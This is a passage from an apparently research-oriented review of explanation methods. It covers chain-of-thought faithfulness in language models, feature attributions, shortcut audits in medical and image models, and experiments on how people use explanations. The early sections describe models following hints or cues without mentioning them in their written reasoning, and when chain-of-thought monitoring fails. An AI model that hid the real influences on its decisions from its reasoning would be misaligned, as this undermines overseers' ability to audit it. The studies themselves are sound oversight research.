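*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) found a similar mix of consistent choices and inaccurate explanations in a simpler task. Models chose between two drugs, policies or software packages, each with four graded attributes. A logistic regression fitted to a model's earlier choices predicted 80 percent of its new ones, so the choices followed a pattern. But the attribute the model named as most important made the largest contribution in the regression only 61 percent of the time. Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the regression, since it mispredicted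 a fifth of the choices.

### What an unmentioned cue shows

If a cue changes a decision but the stated reasons omit it, those reasons are an incomplete account of what the decision depended on. The omission disproves a lender's claim that the letter lists everything that mattered, but the listed reasons may still have influenced the decision.

Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an unmentioned hint can act through the written reasoning. In the religion example, the sentence about religion might make the model more likely to describe the debt ratio as manageable, and that description might then lead to the approval. In that case the approval would depend on the stated reason, but the reasoning would omit what made the ratio look manageable. Researchers can test whether a decision depends on the written reasoning by altering that reasoning,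 letting the model continue from the altered version, and seeing whether the decision changes. Zaman and Srivastava recommend using such tests alongside the cue test. They also found that models mention hints more often when they have more room to write, so some omissions may result from brevity.

A model's mention of a cue does little to show whether the cue influenced its decision. Grok 4.1 Fast, one of the models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested, often remarked on applicants' likely ethnicity and then described it as irrelevant to the finances. The ethnicity could still have influenced the decision, which can be checked only by comparing decisions made with and without that cue.

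An influence missing from a model's explanation is not necessarily improper. If a hiring model favours clearly written applications but its explanations omit this, the employer may still have good reason to want that preference. Arcuschin and colleagues leave it to users of their results to judge whether an influence is proper, since that depends on the criteria for the job.

### When the model needs to write its reasoning down

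Most cue tests use hints that a model can follow without writing out any steps. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, suggests thinking of written reasoning as a scratchpad rather than a report. On this view, a model has little use for a scratchpad when it copies an answer from a hint, but it may need one for a long calculation, which people can then read.

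In *CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks*, Dhoot and Hao (2026) gave 11 models simple hints that revealed the answer and complex hints that had to be worked out. One complex hint required numbering the letters from A = 0 and finding the remainder when X + D is divided by 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the remainder is 2, which points to C. All the models followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, frequently without mentioning them. They rarely followed complex hints, and when they did, their reasoning usually included the working. The experiment cannot show whether the models ignored complex hints because they failed to decode them or for some other reason.

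This helps explain an apparently conflicting finding from Anthropic's 2025 study, in which reasoning mentioned hints less often on harder questions. The hints were easy to follow however hard the question was. Whether reasoning mentions a piece of information seems to depend on whether the model needs to write something down to use it.

If a model deciding on a loan has to add up a year of bank statements, its written reasoning will probably contain the sums, and a reviewer can find the errors in them. But the model needs no working to react to an applicant's name or religion, so its written reasoning is likely to be least informative about the influences that worry auditors most.

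Stated reasons can still help people predict a model's answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other language models tried to predict a model's answers to altered cases, with and without its explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also found an improvement for human readers, although its size depended on how the researchers altered the questions. These results are averages over many cases, and an explanation can improve predictions while omitting an influence that the altered cases don't test.

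A stated reason is easier to check if it is a counterfactual, because the lender can run the altered application through the model. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models more often name changes that reverse their decisions. Prompting the models to build on a rationale made the proposed changes look more like those a person would choose, but fewer of them reversed the decision. A lender that tuned its prompts until the explanations sounded sensible could make them less accurate.

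### Explanations from internal features

Researchers can also examine the model's internal calculations rather than its words. At each layer, an LLM represents text as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a combination of many features, most of them inactive at any moment. One feature might be active mainly in sentences of praise. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, which shows when the feature is active but not how it affects the output.

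Researchers test whether a feature affects the output by changing it. They can set the feature to zero (ablation) or add to it (steering), then let the rest of the network run as usual and compare the outputs. If steering a feature thought to represent praise makes "wonderful" a more likely next word than "awful", the feature affects the output in the expected direction.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) used interventions to test SHAP on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. The researchers trained two classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the features of one layer. They used SHAP to estimate how much each feature contributed to the classifiers' output, averaged over 2,000 sentences. They then steered 116 features one at a time and measured the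 effect on how likely GPT-2 was to produce "wonderful" rather than "awful".

| Classifier | Correlation of SHAP with the size of the effect | Correlation of SHAP with its direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Small neural network | 0.28 | −0.16 |

SHAP was modestly informative about which features mattered. Neither correlation for direction was distinguishable from zero, so the averaged values did not show whether a feature made the output more positive or more negative.

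Averaging probably explains much of the failure on direction, at least for the linear classifier. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and an average activation of 0.5 in the reference sentences. A sentence with an activation of 1 gets an attribution of 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, and a sentence with an activation of 0 gets −1. The two attributions average to 0, even though more of the feature always raises the classifier's output. The weights, which involve no averaging, correlated with direction at 0.41. In a separate test on 100 sentences, SHAP values for individual sentences had correlations with direction of only about 0.1, compared with −0.16 to −0.44 for the averaged values.

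Another limitation is that Xie and Al-Moubayed used SHAP to explain the classifiers but intervened on GPT-2. SHAP's values for the linear classifier are exact, so the weak correlations may mean that the classifier and GPT-2 use the features differently. The result is still a useful warning, because researchers often train such classifiers to find out what a language model relies on.

For the small neural network, SHAP and two gradient methods agreed fairly well with one another, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.80, but all of them agreed poorly with the interventions. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right. The researchers also tested SHAP on sentences with known edits. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, it scored 0.79 at finding the features that responded to an added emotional phrase, but only 0.52 when the edit removed an emotional word. If the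 same holds elsewhere, attributions could fail to show that a decision depended on something missing from a file.

### Models built for checking

Another approach is to design the model so that its attributions are part of the calculation. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this with Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters. They labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with a library of over 33,000 concepts, and trained the model to represent its text as a sum of these concepts just before it chooses a word. In simplified form, the score for a word *y* is

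score(*y*) = Σ *aₖ* (*cₖ* · *w_y*) + *r* · *w_y*

where *aₖ* is the strength of concept *k*, *cₖ* is the direction that represents it, *w_y* holds the output weights for the word, and *r* is whatever the named concepts leave out. If a concept for debt contributes 0.6 to the score for "refuse", deleting it lowers that score by exactly 0.6. Anyone with access to the model can run this check.

The design also addresses a weakness of methods that remove words from the input, which usually give a model text unlike its training data. Steerling-8B was trained to fill in masked words, so it has already processed text with gaps. Madsen and colleagues report that its outputs can be traced to input words and training data as well as to concepts. Its average benchmark performance was within about 10 percent of comparable open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. The penalty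 for the added structure did not grow with model size.

The exact sum covers only the last step, from concepts to words. An ordinary neural network still turns the application into concept strengths, and that network is as hard to interpret as before. The labels can also be wrong or too narrow. If an auditor deletes a concept labelled "religion" and the decisions don't change, that concept made no difference to them, but information about religion could still reach the output through other concepts or through *r*.

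## Audits of models built for real use

Explanation methods have their best record in finding faults that affect a whole model. Unlike researchers in the tests with planted shortcuts, auditors of a real model do not know what a good explanation should show, so they need another way to check whether a suspicious explanation points to a real fault. In the four best-known cases, they checked this in quite different ways. Only the last case concerns a system already in service. The others involve a candidate for a clinical trial, a classifier built for a public benchmark, and reconstructions of published systems.

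### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.) The researchers still decided not to use the networks on patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trace that decision to a discovery in a different model.

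This other model was a set of readable rules, one of which gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule matched the records. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the intensive care that lowered their risk.

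The researchers read the rule and explained it using knowledge of hospital practice, without a post-hoc method. They assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern from the same records. They could have corrected that fault, for instance by retraining without asthma patients, but they had no good way to find out what other faults the networks contained.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to the records of 14,199 patients from the project. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than the 0.846 of a random forest, an opaque method that combines many decision trees. The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause but had not yet confirmed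 it. The curve for heart rate showed that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, because the records gave normal and unmeasured rates as zero.

Because the model adds its terms together, anyone can see how much asthma changed one patient's score. Suppose asthma lowers the log-odds of death by 0.3, and the hospital sends home everyone with a risk below 8 percent (both figures are invented). A patient whose other features imply a risk of 10 percent drops to 7.6 percent and goes home because of her asthma. A patient whose other features imply 2 percent would go home anyway, though the faulty asthma term lowers her score too.

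Whether the term is faulty depends on the model's use, even though the curves stay the same. In the slides for a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana says the original model is correct for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to predict deaths under the usual care, and asthma patients do die less often under that care.

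### Horses and a copyright tag

Computer scientists often call a model that relies on a shortcut a "Clever Hans". According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), the name comes from a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading the questioners' facial expressions. The best-known example in image recognition also involves horses.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a public collection of photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network and the other an older type of model based on Fisher vectors, which summarise small patches of an image. The two ranked pictures of horses almost equally well, with an average precision (a measure of ranking quality) of 82 percent for the network and 80 percent for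 the older model.

The researchers made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, a post-hoc method that works backwards through a model, dividing the output among its parts until each pixel has a share. The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, but the older model's maps often highlighted the lower left corner, where some pictures had a copyright tag. The researchers then searched the collection and found that about a fifth of the horse pictures had such tags, which nobody had noticed in almost a decade of use.

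The researchers edited the pictures to confirm the fault. When they removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, the older model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer stayed the same. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the older model classified the car as a horse.

This establishes that the output for the edited photograph depended on the tag. The original answer was still correct, since the picture did show a horse. Most horse pictures have no tag, so the model must have recognised them by other means. The researchers grouped similar heat maps and found that the model also responded to horses with riders and to the wooden hurdles used in show jumping. An auditor who knew only that the model relied on tags could not tell which of these features had produced a particular answer.

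The same sorting exposed a fault in the neural network, which had seemed sound. The network needed square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of each photograph. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it to recognise aeroplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. The researchers had already looked through heat maps for all 20 kinds of object without noticing the fault.

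### COVID-19 and the source of an X-ray

In 2020, many research groups reported models that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that this accuracy came from how the training data had been assembled. A typical dataset combined 112,120 images without COVID-19, all from one American hospital, with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites. A model could use any consistent difference between the two sources to separate positive from negative images perfectly.

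DeGrave told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that developers had mostly published instructions for building their models instead of the models themselves. His team therefore followed the instructions, with small variations, and audited hundreds of the resulting models. The findings apply to the general approach, and a particular published model could be better or worse.

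The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. The researchers considered other explanations for the drop, but simpler models did no better. The drop also remained when they counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, so it was not simply due to infected patients whose lungs looked normal.

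To find out what the models were using, the team made heat maps with a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. Some maps highlighted the lungs, as they should. Others highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm, arrows drawn on the image, or the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The team also trained networks to make negative images look positive and positive images look negative. These networks changed the lungs but frequently added or removed the letters too.

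The researchers then swapped the letters between one positive and one negative image. This lowered the log-odds of COVID-19 by 5.63 for the positive image and raised them by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplies the odds by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much, and only about four raised the negative image's score as much. Shoulders tended to appear in the top corners of positive images, and moving them there in a negative image also raised its score far more than most random changes did.

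These edits show that the letters and the shoulders affected the outputs for particular images, but not whether those patients had COVID-19 or whether signs of disease in the lungs also contributed to the scores.

A model that relies on a shortcut can still pass a test at other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in both of their datasets, so a model that relied on positioning would keep some of its accuracy on the test images from Spain. They conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This is plausible, but they did not measure the exact share.

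An earlier study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), pooled X-rays from two hospital systems with different rates of pneumonia. Ranking cases by their hospital system's average rate, without looking at the images, gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both systems scored 0.931 on the pooled images and 0.815 at a third hospital. A model that recognised only the hospital system would give every patient in that system the same score, so it could not help a doctor there decide which of her patients had pneumonia.

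### Cost as a stand-in for need

American health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients with complex needs for extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the extra care. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

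The researchers compared the scores with patients' medical records. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. If equally sick patients had received equal priority, Black patients would have made up 46.5 percent of those who qualified automatically, instead of 17.7 percent.

The developers had trained the algorithm to predict next year's medical costs, and its scores were about equally well calibrated for both groups. At the median score, care the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average, partly because they had less access to it. As a measure of need, the scores were therefore biased against Black patients.

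An explanation of the algorithm's output would probably not have revealed this. Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but one struggles to get to appointments and cost $1,800 less last year. A faithful explanation of her lower score might cite her lower spending and fewer procedures. The prediction may well be accurate, since she will probably cost less next year too. Yet she needs the extra appointments at least as much as the other patient. Someone who knew the algorithm predicted cost might suspect a problem, but would need separate health data to confirm it.

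Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new models, which differed only in what they predicted, and looked at the patients in the top 3 percent of each model's scores:

| Target | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
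| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models perform fairly similarly by the usual measures of prediction, but the share of Black patients in the top group almost doubles from the first to the third. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on almost 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

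This is strong evidence about the algorithm as a whole, but it does not identify which patients the hospital wrongly left out. That would require looking at each patient's health and likely benefit. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy for need, though a more direct one than cost.

### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

Post-hoc explanations contributed to only two of these four discoveries, and in neither case did they prove anything on their own. Researchers used the heat maps for horses and X-rays to choose which part of an image to edit, and the edits established that the output depended on that part. To call that dependence a fault, the researchers also had to know that a copyright tag has nothing to do with horses and that the letters on an X-ray are not a sign of disease. With the X-rays, the first warnings were the way the data had been assembled and the drop in accuracy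 at other hospitals. The heat maps then helped narrow down the cause.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) bases a general defence on this use of explanations. Oh argues that an explanation that is only approximately right can still be valuable to science if it suggests testable hypotheses and researchers test them. The horse case fits this argument well, because removing a tag from a picture takes a few minutes, so an auditor can check many false leads for each real fault. The successes here are therefore compatible with the high rate of false alarms in tests with planted shortcuts.

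We cannot infer from these successes how often explanations find faults, because researchers write papers about the faults they discover, while a fault that every heat map missed leaves no record. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that critics have gone too far, yet it accepts that such explanations may not reliably detect a model's use of spurious correlations. DeGrave and colleagues go further than their evidence when they call explainable AI a prerequisite for using medical models in clinics. Their audit supports a requirement to look for shortcuts, and heat maps are one way to do that.

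The defence also assumes that whoever receives the explanation can test it, which our loan applicant usually cannot do.

### Why a clean explanation does not clear a model

An auditor who sees nothing wrong in some heat maps may have looked at the wrong pictures. If a fifth of horse pictures have a tag, a random sample of five will contain no tagged pictures about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If a shortcut appears in one picture in a hundred, a random sample of 100 will miss it 37 percent of the time. When she does see an affected picture, she may not recognise the problem, as happened with the padding around the aeroplanes.

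Some shortcuts are spread across the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found that the positive and negative images in COVIDx, a popular public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, differed in sharpness and contrast. A model could measure either property in the lungs, and its heat map would then highlight the lungs, just as it would for a model that had found signs of disease.

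A readable model can also miss patterns that an opaque one has learned from the same data. The abstract of a later AAAS talk on the pneumonia study, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, gives an example from the 1990s project. The rules revealed the problem with asthma but contained nothing about chest pain or heart disease, and the speaker believes the neural networks had learned misleading patterns for both. Anyone who relied on the rules to find such problems would have corrected the networks for asthma alone and left those patterns in place.

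A model whose heat maps look sound can still be much less accurate on images from new sources. *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence based on chest radiographs* describes a model whose heat maps emphasised lung lesions. Its AUC was 0.925 on images from its own sources, but 0.839 and 0.798 on two outside sets. The model may have used a shortcut, which the heat maps cannot rule out, but the drop does not prove this because the outside patients may have been harder to diagnose.

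A 2025 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Diagnostic Technologies*, still treats the highlighting of lesions as a sign that COVID-19 models give doctors reliable support.

### Checking the data and the decisions

Some newer audits rely less on explanations, for example by looking for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains the model. The study of COVIDx did this with detector models, each certified to respond to a particular image property. If a detector for sharpness can tell positive images from negative ones, sharpness is available as a shortcut. Three collections that medical professionals had put together showed no such differences between positive and negative images. In 2025, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* introduced AutoQC, a free set of tools that gives developers statistics on a large collection of X-rays and suggests which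 images a person should check. Such data checks can show that a shortcut is available, but not that a particular model uses it.

Another approach is to test decisions directly, as Arcuschin and colleagues did in their 2026 audit of language models. A language model supplied hypotheses, as heat maps had for images, and the auditors tested them by comparing decisions on paired applications. They did not have to trust any explanation of the decisions.

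Both approaches would have had trouble with the health-care algorithm. Changing a patient's race would not have changed her score, because race was not an input, and a check for errors in the cost records could have found none.

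## Experiments on how people use explanations

A doctor who sees a heat map beside a flagged scan has to decide fairly soon whether to accept the flag, without the weeks an auditor can spend testing what the map suggests. The explanation helps her if it makes her more likely to accept correct flags and reject incorrect ones. Many experiments have tested whether explanations do this, and the average benefit is small.

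### Overreliance and appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's right outputs and rejecting its wrong ones. Overreliance is accepting wrong outputs, and underreliance is rejecting right ones. Reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a review of 229 studies, reports that researchers often measure reliance from what people do, such as how much weight they give to advice. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it, and seldom use standard scales.

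More trust is an improvement only if the outputs deserve it. Suppose a doctor reviews 100 scans with a model that says "disease" or "no disease" and is right about 80 of them. Whenever she rejects the model's answer, she gives the opposite one. (The figures are invented.)

| | Right answers she accepts (of 80) | Wrong answers she accepts (of 20) | Her correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 68 | 8 | 80 |
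| Explanations that make every answer more convincing | 74 | 14 | 80 |
| Explanations that help her spot errors | 74 | 4 | 90 |

The convincing explanations lead her to accept 12 more answers than she did without explanations, and she would probably report more trust in the model, but she is correct no more often. With the explanations that help her spot errors, she accepts only 2 more answers but makes 10 more correct decisions.

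The result also depends on how often the model is right. If it were right about 95 scans and she accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the convincing explanations would raise her correct decisions from about 84 to about 89. An experiment that uses only correct advice will therefore find a benefit from anything that makes advice more persuasive. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians were most accurate when AI advice came with marks on the image, and non-specialists gained the most. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports a gain. Because both experiments used only correct advice, they could not detect overreliance.

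*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also tested wrong predictions, with results similar to the second row of the table. People relied on the AI more when it gave explanations, but much of the increase came from cases where its prediction was wrong, and people's accuracy did not meaningfully change. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes an earlier experiment on predicting people's incomes, in which feature-based explanations tended to increase overreliance when the AI was wrong.

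Most of the studies in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a systematic review, found that explanations made clinicians more trusting and more willing to use AI. The review warns that this trust can become blind. Freiesleben and König object to designing explanations to persuade people to trust a model, because an explanation should give them grounds for deciding whether to trust it.

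### Clinicians and a biased model

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers of medical AI to make their models' logic as transparent as possible, so that clinicians can review it. In a study published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether this would help clinicians catch a faulty model. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, from 13 states according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024).

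Each clinician took an online survey with nine descriptions of patients in acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinician assessed three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist gives the order:

1. Two patients without any AI, to measure baseline accuracy.
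2. Six patients with AI predictions. McKnight's Senior Living adds that three of these came from standard models and three from deliberately biased ones.
3. One patient with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map with each prediction and 231 to see predictions alone. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that this model's heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

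Baseline accuracy was 73.0 percent. The predictions changed it by these amounts, in percentage points:

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost to the biased models. Healthcare Dive reports that this difference was not statistically significant, though the experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit. The biased models mainly reduced specificity, meaning they led clinicians to diagnose diseases that patients did not have.

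The possible harm was also much larger than the possible gain. If these patients are typical, showing clinicians predictions without heat maps would make them more accurate overall only if fewer than about one in five predictions came from a biased model.

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the faulty explanations obvious and expected clinicians to notice them. To benefit from the explanations, a clinician had to recognise that bone density is not a sign of pneumonia and then discount the prediction. The results do not show which step failed. Some clinicians may have ignored the maps or not known how to read them, while others may have noticed the problem and still given the prediction some weight.

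### What people learn from a correct explanation

Developers who compare explanation methods usually prefer the more faithful one because they assume it will help people understand the model better. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* with 200 online participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree.

Each participant saw a series of jagged lines and predicted whether an AI would label each one A or B. Every line contained a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) at a random position, among random bumps of similar size. A heat map highlighted part of the line. The researchers had simulated both the data and the AI's decisions, so they knew which part determined each decision. To make the heat map less correct, they moved it sideways until it covered only 85, 70 or 55 percent of that part. Participants practised on 20 lines, learning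 the AI's answer after each, then predicted 20 more without feedback. Random guesses would be right about 50 percent of the time.

| Overlap with the part that mattered | Average accuracy | Participants who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70 and 55 percent overlap than at 100, and the results for 85 percent were inconclusive. Reducing the overlap from 70 to 55 percent made no meaningful difference, since participants were already close to guessing at 70 percent. A method can therefore score better on faithfulness without being more useful to people.

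Even perfectly correct heat maps helped only some participants. At 100 percent overlap, 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 80 percent of the AI's answers, while many of the others stayed near chance. Of those 23, nine described the wrong rule and two said they had found no pattern or described only the heat map. Participants still had to work out for themselves what mattered in the areas the maps highlighted.

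People were also poor judges of their own understanding. With fully correct maps, 59 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With 55 percent overlap, 37 percent still agreed, although the group's predictions were barely better than guesses. Ratings correlated with accuracy only when the maps were fully correct, and then only modestly. A developer who asked users whether an explanation had helped could easily get the wrong answer.

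The simulated AI was always right, so the experiment does not show whether people can use an explanation to catch an error. It also had no group without heat maps, so it cannot show whether the less correct heat maps were useless or misleading.

### The average effect on accuracy

Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles in which people chose between set answers. It measures effects in standard deviations of people's scores. If the standard deviation of accuracy were 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 would be a gain of 5 points.

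People with an AI's predictions and explanations did better than people with no help, by 0.52. They did better than people with the predictions alone by only 0.09, or about one point in the example, so most of the benefit came from the predictions. Even the small gain from explanations may be an overestimate, because it was larger in weaker studies. Haag rated the risk that flaws in design or reporting had distorted each result. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not statistically significant.

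The type of explanation made no clear difference either. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these differences were not significant. Because Haag measured overall accuracy, an average near zero could hide a gain when the AI was right and a loss when it was wrong.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a similar result among specialists. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent unaided, 87.7 percent with AI predictions, and 88.5 percent with both predictions and heat maps. The increase from adding heat maps was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7 percent, as having a low risk of bias.

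A larger analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), *AutoAnalysis*, seems more favourable to explanations. It used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, and the gain was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory, and it compares different experiments, which may also have differed in their tasks or in how good the AI was. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse, by 0.35, than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

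### When explanations have helped

Some experiments have found that explanations improve performance even compared with AI predictions alone. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with plain AI support and with explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to patients with and without melanoma, was 79.9 percent with plain support and 82.7 percent with explanations, an effect size of 0.29. Thirty-four did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. Each dermatologist worked in both conditions. Haag excludes studies with this design because practice in one condition can affect performance in the next.

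Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Senoner and others in which radiologists using AI to find lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than without them. The heat maps made them more likely both to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and others in which explanations reduced overreliance in some cases.

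Explanations may help when they make the AI's answer quick to check. If a map points to a possible lesion, a radiologist can examine that spot faster than the whole image. A loan officer who learns that a score depended on a recent default can look up whether the default belongs to this applicant. An attribution of 0.30 gives the officer nothing comparable to check. This would also explain a finding in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, a study of people reading radiology reports. In tasks where both the reader and the AI had been wrong, seeing the explanation for the AI's wrong prediction moved readers to the correct answer. It is less clear why the clinicians in the JAMA experiment gained so little, since a highlighted bone is also quick to see. Perhaps the highlight gave them a reason to doubt the prediction without showing whether the patient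 had pneumonia.

Explanations may also help only when people learn how their decisions turned out. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro's team. They compared people working with AI against the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. With explanations but no feedback on the correct answers, the combination did worse by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30, although that estimate rests on only 24 results and is compatible with no effect. Feedback made no clear difference when there were no explanations.

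This suggests that people can learn from feedback which explanations accompany reliable answers. However, none of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so other differences between the studies may explain the result. The explanation must also contain something to learn from. Every participant in Baer and colleagues' experiment received feedback during practice, but only the group with fully correct maps rose clearly above chance in that phase.

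### Objections to the experiments

Many of these tasks are arguably artificial. According to Berger and colleagues, the typical study had a single session, about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback. A hospital doctor can use the same system for months, question the patient and order another test. Clinicians in the JAMA experiment, an online survey, could do none of these things.

But working conditions are not always better for learning. A lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and a doctor may learn the true diagnosis weeks later or not at all. An experiment without feedback may be fairly realistic for such jobs. Berger's result therefore gives employers a reason to arrange feedback where they can, but little reason to expect a benefit without it.

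Some evidence supports the objection that participants lack training. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people recruited through online work platforms benefited less from AI than other participants. But expertise has not solved the problem. The neurosurgeons gained almost nothing from heat maps, and the hospital clinicians became less accurate when they used biased models. The clinicians were experts in medicine but may have known little about heat maps. Training them to recognise a map that highlights the wrong place might help, but the JAMA experiment did not test this.

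The types of explanation that researchers chose to test may also explain some of the failures. Heat maps show only a location, while the dermatologists' explanations gave more information and had a larger effect than the average in Haag's analysis. However, poor faithfulness cannot account for all the failures, because Baer's best maps were correct by design and the fault was clearly visible in the maps for the biased medical models.

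### Useful explanations and true ones

If people decide better with an explanation, that is not evidence that the explanation is true of the model. Suppose a hospital's software flags a scan, and a second program with no access to the first outlines the most suspicious spot. If the outlines usually contain real lesions, doctors will make better decisions with them, even if the hospital wrongly presents them as the reason for the flag. Conversely, in the JAMA experiment, maps that correctly pointed to an irrelevant feature did little to protect clinicians from the model's errors.

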